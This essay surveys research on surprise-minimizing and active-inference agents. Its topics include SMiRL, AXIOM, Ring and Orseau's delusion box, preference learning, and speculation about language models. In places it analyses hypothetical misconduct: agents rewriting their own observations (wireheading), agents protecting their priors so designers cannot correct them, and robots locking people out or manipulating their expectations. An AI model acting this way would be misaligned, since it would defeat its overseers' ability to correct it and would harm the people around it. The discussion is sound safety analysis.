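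They tested this in sets of four rooms, some dark and others with things like flashing lights. SMiRL stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face the wall, and RND got distracted by the lights. The combined agent visited every room over the course of training. In one environment, Control first learned to go to a dark room, then Explore learned to go back to the noisy one, and then Control learned to lock the door.

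In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single agent to choose before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. After each episode, the agent compares the entropy of its states with that of an agent acting at random. It learns to favour whichever motive produces the larger difference, whether its entropy is higher or lower.

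In a maze where nothing else moved, the agent that only avoided surprise stood still, while the one that sought surprise found the goal. In a field of butterflies flying at random, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, because they would otherwise keep changing the scene, and the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. The agent that could switch between the two aims learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in a large field, where it caught more than half the butterflies. But in a small field, where even a random agent catches most of them, it learned to leave them alone. It was controlling its entropy as intended, but its reward did not depend on catching butterflies, which was what the researchers wanted it to do.

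These results can also depend on details of the training. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL outscored every other method, including their own, which did best in the other three games they tried. They thought SMiRL succeeded because avoiding surprise meant avoiding the cars. Hugessen and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their surprise-avoiding agent scored zero in the same game.

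### Active-inference systems since 2025

Recent active-inference systems get their goals from their designers, so they don't simply look for whatever has become familiar. *AXIOM* (2025), a paper partly by researchers at the company VERSES, describes a program that learns simple video games from screen images. The program divides each image into objects, then learns how they move and what happens when they meet. It chooses plans by their expected free energy, which here combines the points and the information it expects to gain.

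The researchers gave it only 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games, and compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement-learning programs that learn from relatively little data. These are the average total scores in half of the games:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
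| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |

AXIOM learned much faster in several games than the two models it was compared with, and it was far smaller (at most 1.6 million parameters, against 420 million for DreamerV3). The paper reports that it did at least as well as both in every game, but its average scores in Cross and Drive were lower than theirs. The reward for information also seems to have lowered its scores. Without that reward, its average was higher in eight of the ten games, although many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that the reward led AXIOM into states that were informative but carried penalties.

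The games were also deliberately simple, and the rivals improved when they had more time. AXIOM's designers built in its assumptions about objects, and they hope later versions will learn such assumptions from data. They haven't yet tried AXIOM on the more complicated tasks common in reinforcement learning.

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a real robot arm to move balls and a lid between a dish, a pot and a pan. The robot's goal is a preferred camera image, and a plan scores better the closer its predicted image is to this one. A plan also scores better if it would reduce the robot's uncertainty, for example about whether the closed pot contains a ball. Comparing every possible movement would take too long, so the robot chooses from a limited set of actions learned from human demonstrations. They report that the robot had high success rates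 and switched between exploring and pursuing its goal.

*EcoNet* (2025) applies active inference to managing household energy, again with preferences written into the model. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but the supporting studies it cites are from 2018 to 2021.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

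The SMiRL agent that turned to face the wall made its observations predictable without changing anything in the room. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can do this much more thoroughly, because it has a "delusion box" that can rewrite its observations before they reach it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it.

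Their idealised agents consider every computable environment that fits what they have observed, give each environment a prior weight, and take the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could do this, but Ring and Orseau think these agents show the limits that real ones might approach. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to think a box probably exists, and that the world outside can't interfere with the box's program. They call their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments" because most of the arguments aren't rigorous proofs.

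The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments, by weight, so the number of mistakes an agent makes while learning a fact is roughly the number of times that fact's prior weight has to double to reach 1. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and the agent's actual environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent would need about 20 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn everything about the world behind it. Long before then, it can program the box to show an endless row of zeros, for example, and predict every one correctly.

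The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out environments with as much total weight as it can. If it programmed the box to show zeros, it would learn nothing about the world outside from seeing them. So as long as it relied on the box, it could never reduce the weight of the remaining environments below one in a million, the combined weight of all those that contain a box. By looking at the real world, it could bring that weight much closer to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument is about a version that already knows its environment when it plans, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The agent might still keep watching a noisy screen, since every unpredictable picture would rule out more environments.

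Ring and Orseau also argue that an agent whose goal depends only on what it observes will use the box. Fujii and Murata's robot would have the same incentive if it could alter the signal from its camera, because its goal is an image.

So far, the agents lose nothing by blinding themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change an agent's code, which could destroy its ability to pursue its aim. The prediction-seeking agent now faces what they call a "cruel dilemma". To protect itself, it has to learn about the world, but it will make wrong predictions while it learns. They suspect the box would still appeal to it.

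*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to this analysis, recommends that agents calculate utility from their model of the environment instead of directly from their observations. A robot whose goal was to have a ball in the pan, not just an image of one, would then gain nothing by altering its camera. This requires an accurate model, but the reply points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The proposal helps less with the prediction-seeking agent, because that agent isn't trying to bring about anything in the world behind its observations.

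## Whether minimizing surprise would limit an artificial agent's goals

How far minimizing surprise would limit an artificial agent's goals depends on the source of the probabilities that determine what counts as surprising. The designer can fix these probabilities, the agent can learn them from its own history, or it may be able to change them itself.

### Preferences that the designer fixes

Suppose a designer wants a machine to make paperclips. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she would assign a reward *r* to each outcome *o*, such as one point for each paperclip made that day. She can turn this reward into a preference prior by making an outcome's probability grow exponentially with its reward:

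$$p(o \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(o)/t}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_o e^{r(o)/t}$$

The normalizer *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature *t* determines how strongly the machine prefers higher rewards. Each extra paperclip makes an outcome 2.7 times as probable under the prior at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as probable at 0.1.

The surprisal of an outcome is then ln *Z* − *r*(*o*)/*t*. Since *Z* and *t* are the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest expected surprisal also has the highest expected reward. A machine that minimizes surprisal under this prior makes the same choices as one that maximizes paperclips.

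Active-inference agents usually minimize the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes instead. This is the expected surprisal minus the entropy *H* of the predicted outcomes:

$$D = \ln Z - \frac{1}{t}\big(\mathbb{E}[r] + t\,H\big)$$

These agents maximize expected reward plus a bonus for varied outcomes, which equals the entropy of the outcomes multiplied by the temperature *t*. Suppose one plan always produces five paperclips a day, and another produces two or seven with equal probability, for an average of 4.5. The varied plan has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the steady plan has none. At a temperature of 1, the varied plan scores higher, with 5.19 against 5, but at 0.5 it scores only 4.85, so the agent would choose the steady plan.

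*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) uses the same exponential formula to treat reinforcement learning as a special case of minimizing divergence. The conversion also works in reverse, because the logarithm of a prior can serve as a reward. *Active inference* (2019) therefore describes the distinction between seeking reward and fulfilling prior preferences as false in one sense.

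In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the plans with the lowest expected free energy all maximize expected reward. The remaining terms only break ties, favouring plans that keep more options open and make observations more informative. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and infers its situation exactly. Even then, the standard method guarantees the best action only when the agent plans one step ahead. For longer plans, it counts later actions that the agent wouldn't choose once it saw what had happened. A recursive method called sophisticated inference leaves these out and finds the best action over any finite number of steps.

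The construction also requires *Z* to be finite. If there were no limit to the number of paperclips the machine could observe, the sum would be infinite and the prior would not exist. But a camera with finitely many pixels can produce only finitely many images, so this requirement rules out very little in practice. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a clever surprise minimizer with a paperclip prior.

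Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, point out that Bayesian inference by itself contains no goals, so they add a "separate and exogenous" distribution for what the agent desires. In their simulation, where this distribution had two peaks, an agent minimizing surprisal aimed only for the higher peak, while an agent minimizing divergence reproduced both. They think this may explain why people offered one option that pays off 90 per cent of the time and another that pays off 10 per cent of the time often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time.

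Some versions of the theory do restrict the prior. The derivations in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) assume that an agent's preferences and forecasts use the same model of how the world produces observations. For example, if a fuel gauge is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the tank is full or empty, an agent can't prefer to see the reading "full" 99 per cent of the time, because even a preference for the tank to always be full gives that reading a probability of only 0.9. The agent can still prefer the tank to be full 99 per cent of the time, which is what a designer would normally care about.

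Researchers also disagree about the objective itself. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) separates active inference from the free energy principle and derives a criterion for action that differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term. Such a change affects how much variety an agent seeks, but a designer can still choose what the agent prefers.

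*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) compares active inference with the economist's agent, who maximizes expected utility but uses up resources by deliberating. The two objectives coincide only when the agent can observe everything relevant. The preferences may also differ, unless utility is linear or active inference allows each agent its own utility function. The paper suggests that allowing individual utility functions conflicts with the physicalist outlook behind active inference. An engineer can ignore this conflict and choose any prior, but it is more of a problem for someone who, like Hohwy, starts from what any self-organising thing must do to exist, because that starting point doesn't determine which utility function an agent should have.

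In practice, specifying a good prior is about as hard as specifying a good reward. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that agents struggle to match preferred observations when these are as detailed as images. Some researchers therefore reuse rewards from reinforcement learning, but these rewards work well only in carefully engineered environments. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences. They compared four priors for an agent navigating a simple grid. Agents with intermediate goals along the route performed best but learned less about the grid.

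### Preferences learned from the agent's history

An agent's goals are more limited if its preferences come from what it has already observed, as they do in SMiRL. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes an active-inference agent of this kind, called Pepper. Pepper starts with no preference between states and first learns how its environment works. It then acts for a short episode, adds the states it visited to its preferences, and uses the new preferences to plan the next episode.

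The researchers tested Pepper on a grid of ice with holes and a goal, after removing the usual reward for reaching the goal. When the grid didn't change, the agent came to prefer a small part of it and stayed there. When they repeatedly rearranged the grid and moved the starting point, the same learning rule left the agent's preferences uncertain, and it kept exploring.

Early accidents can matter just as much. Suppose a household robot can spend each day either folding laundry or sorting screws, and both jobs are perfectly predictable. We start its record with one imaginary day of each. If somebody happens to give it laundry on the first day, its prior for laundry rises to 2/3. Another day of laundry then has a surprisal of 0.41 nats and a day of screws 1.10, so it chooses laundry. After ten days of laundry, the surprisals are 0.09 and 2.48 nats. An identical robot that began with screws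 would come to favor screws just as strongly.

If the laundry basket were empty on a random half of days, though, a robot that planned far enough ahead would switch to screws, just as the robot in the rain did better by entering its shelter.

An agent that minimizes surprise tends to pursue what it can keep stable. It is unlikely to aim at ending a disease, for example, because it has never observed a world without the disease, and its model may not generalise far enough to make that world familiar. It would also have trouble pursuing a growing stock of paperclips, but whether it would keep making them depends on what its engineers let it observe. If it observed the total number in the warehouse, every new paperclip would produce a number it had never seen, so it would do better to stop production. If it observed only its hourly output, a steady rate would soon become familiar, and it could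 go on making paperclips indefinitely.

Learning preferences this way also removes the distinction between what an agent values and what it is used to. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) contrasts active inference with models that separate an agent's utilities from its prior inclinations. In those models, the robot could get used to laundry without valuing it. Active inference combines the two in a single prior, so if the robot learns that prior from experience, it comes to value familiar things. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that preferences learned this way may conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example.

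A designer can reduce the influence of accidents on an agent's preferences by choosing the experience it learns from. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) have an agent learn its preferences from expert demonstrations instead of from its own behaviour. The range of possible goals is then as wide as the range of experts, and may include harmful goals such as burglary.

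### An agent that can change its own preferences

Hohwy's 2026 book claims that self-evidencing helps explain how people "explore and shape" their own preferences. A program that could edit its own prior would have much more control over its preferences than people do. It might make them trivially easy to satisfy, or protect the ones it has. Which it does depends, as with the agent in the dark room, on whether it judges the change by its present prior or by the one it would have afterwards.

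Hafner and colleagues observe that minimizing divergence can describe any system that has settled into a pattern, because one can choose the pattern itself as the target. An agent that judged by its later prior could likewise make its own behaviour the target. The paperclip machine could follow either its steady plan or its varied plan, then reduce its divergence to zero by adopting a prior that matched the results.

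An agent that minimized surprisal would drift towards whatever it could make completely predictable, much as in the dark-room objection. Even with a perfectly matching prior, the varied plan has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats, because two outcomes remain possible, while the steady plan has none.

A machine whose prior favoured paperclips would refuse to exchange it for one that favoured staples if it judged the exchange by its current prior. Bostrom argues on similar grounds that agents pursuing almost any final goal have a reason to keep that goal. But the machine can protect its prior only if its self-model represents the prior as a cause of what it will do.

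Existing programs use different priors. Berseth and colleagues reward a SMiRL agent according to its latest model, so the agent can benefit from changing that model. Pepper plans with the preferences it has learned so far and updates them afterwards, so they can drift without Pepper choosing to change them. A designer could also write a program that kept a permanent copy of its first prior and evaluated everything against that copy.

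The same assumption matters when an agent can alter its inputs. Some agents would use Ring and Orseau's delusion box to do this. But a machine whose prior was about the paperclips themselves would gain nothing by tampering with its camera, unless it would also accept a new model in which the picture counted as proof that the paperclips existed.

Both kinds of agent have safety drawbacks. Designers can't rely on an agent that drifts to keep the goals they gave it, and an agent that protects its prior has a reason to stop them from correcting a mistake they made when they first set it.

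### Whether a predictable agent would be safe

An agent that minimizes surprisal does so under its own model, so its behavior need not be predictable to other people. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes by following a memorized list that looks random. It knows every turn in advance, so its choices have zero surprisal under its own model. Someone trying to guess the route without the list would face 0.69 nats of surprisal at every choice. A robot planning a theft could likewise be entirely clear about what it was going to do.

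An agent that minimizes surprise also has to deal with the people around it, who are often hard to predict. Berseth and colleagues list other agents among the sources of disruption in realistic environments. Their agents fled from enemies in the maze and learned to shoot them in Doom, as a player should. But the reward for familiar observations doesn't distinguish an enemy from an unpredictable neighbour.

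Suppose a robot shares a house with a man who is equally likely to come home at five, six, seven or eight. His arrival has a surprisal of 1.39 nats each evening. The robot could reduce this to zero by asking him every morning when he'll be back, or by locking him out. Minimizing surprisal about his arrival doesn't favor either option, so the choice depends on the robot's other preferences and on which option is easier. If the robot also valued information, it would have a reason to let him come and go, but also a reason to experiment on him.

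Supporters of active inference have proposed safer designs that take people's models of the world into account. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the evidence for her model of the world, and harm as its negative. They call a machine aligned with her if its behaviour has high evidence under *her* model. They want machines to infer people's models from their behaviour and then act to fulfil the preferences in those models.

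This answers the objection about the delivery robot, because the machine now has to be predictable to somebody else. It also gives the robot in the shared house a reason not to lock the man out, since he expects and prefers to sleep in his own bed. But Da Costa and colleagues say that no existing system can model other agents in the way their proposal requires when those agents' models differ from its own. They also warn that empathy, by which they mean having beliefs about other minds, doesn't make a machine benevolent. A competitor could use the same understanding to manipulate people. Conforming to people's expectations doesn't guarantee helping them either, since a rock conforms to them just by lying still.

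To illustrate the proposal, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The machine's only preference concerns how much harm a person suffers, and its prior could make the probability of harm fall exponentially with the amount of harm. By the conversion described earlier, this is the same as a reward that falls by a fixed amount for each unit of harm. Any safety this provides comes from the designer's choice of goal, and a designer using ordinary reinforcement learning could choose the same goal.

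The definition of harm causes further difficulties. A machine looking after an old man who expects his friends to visit on Sundays could increase the evidence for his model by arranging the visits, or by gradually persuading him to expect nobody. The second option would change his expectations in the way a drifting agent changes its own. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that even a benevolent machine might find it useful to manipulate people for their own well-being. To rule this out, the machine would have to judge the man's life by the preferences he has now, or by those he would endorse on reflection, and increasing the evidence for his model requires neither.

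Da Costa and colleagues also argue that minimizing expected free energy makes agents cautious. An agent avoids outcomes that its prior makes very improbable, and when a request is unclear, it may ask questions before acting. Asking is sensible, since an assistant that checks what someone meant will make fewer mistakes. The agent's caution about disasters depends on the probabilities in its prior. If the prior gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of causing it has a risk of only 0.08 nats. In fuller versions of expected free energy, such as the one that Torresan and colleagues use, a plan also scores better if it would teach the agent how the world works. An agent that expected to learn 0.1 nats from the plan would accept the chance of disaster. Its designer could prevent this by making the disaster far more improbable under the prior, but only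 if she had anticipated that disaster.

### Language models

Most of the artificial systems that people now talk to began by learning to predict text. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare such language models with active-inference agents. A model learns from text by reducing its prediction error, as a brain is thought to do in perception. Its outputs also affect the world, for instance when people follow its advice or publish what it writes. On their account, it mostly lacks feedback, because training rarely exposes it to the effects of its outputs.

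They expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons. A model's writing might end up in its successor's training data, developers might train new versions on users' conversations, or a model might learn continuously while people used it. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find herself on the screens by waving. They also predicted that models would develop a drive to make the world fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

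The prediction about self-awareness is easier to accept than the one about a drive. A system learning from a fixed collection of text can't change that text, so it can reduce its error only by changing its predictions. Hafner and colleagues make the corresponding mathematical point that the entropy of the inputs drops out of the objective when an agent can't influence them. Feeding a model's writing into later training data doesn't automatically change this. The next model will learn to predict that writing, but the first model won't have been rewarded for making later text more predictable. A drive to do so would need some process that favoured outputs for making later text more predictable, such as learning from long interactions, or developers repeatedly keeping the models with the lowest error. If developers instead reward a model for being helpful or finishing tasks, its goals come mainly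 from those rewards, just as an agent's goals come mainly from its prior when a designer fixes it.

A language model might still resemble the agents in Velleman's theory if its expectations about itself influenced what it did. Accurate self-prediction wouldn't be enough to show this, because the same training could produce both a model's correct prediction that it would choose the cheaper of two hotels and the choice itself. A better test would be to give the model a false description of itself, for example as a big spender, and see whether it then booked the expensive hotel.

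Researchers would need a comparison here, just as Grusec and Redler needed one to separate the effects of description from those of praise. Any text about big spenders might make extravagant continuations more likely, so researchers should also test the same description applied to somebody else. If only the description of the model itself had an effect, its self-description would be helping to cause its behaviour. This still wouldn't show that the model has a drive for self-understanding, since it might just be playing the part it was given. But it would mean that developers and others could partly determine a model's goals by telling it what it is like.
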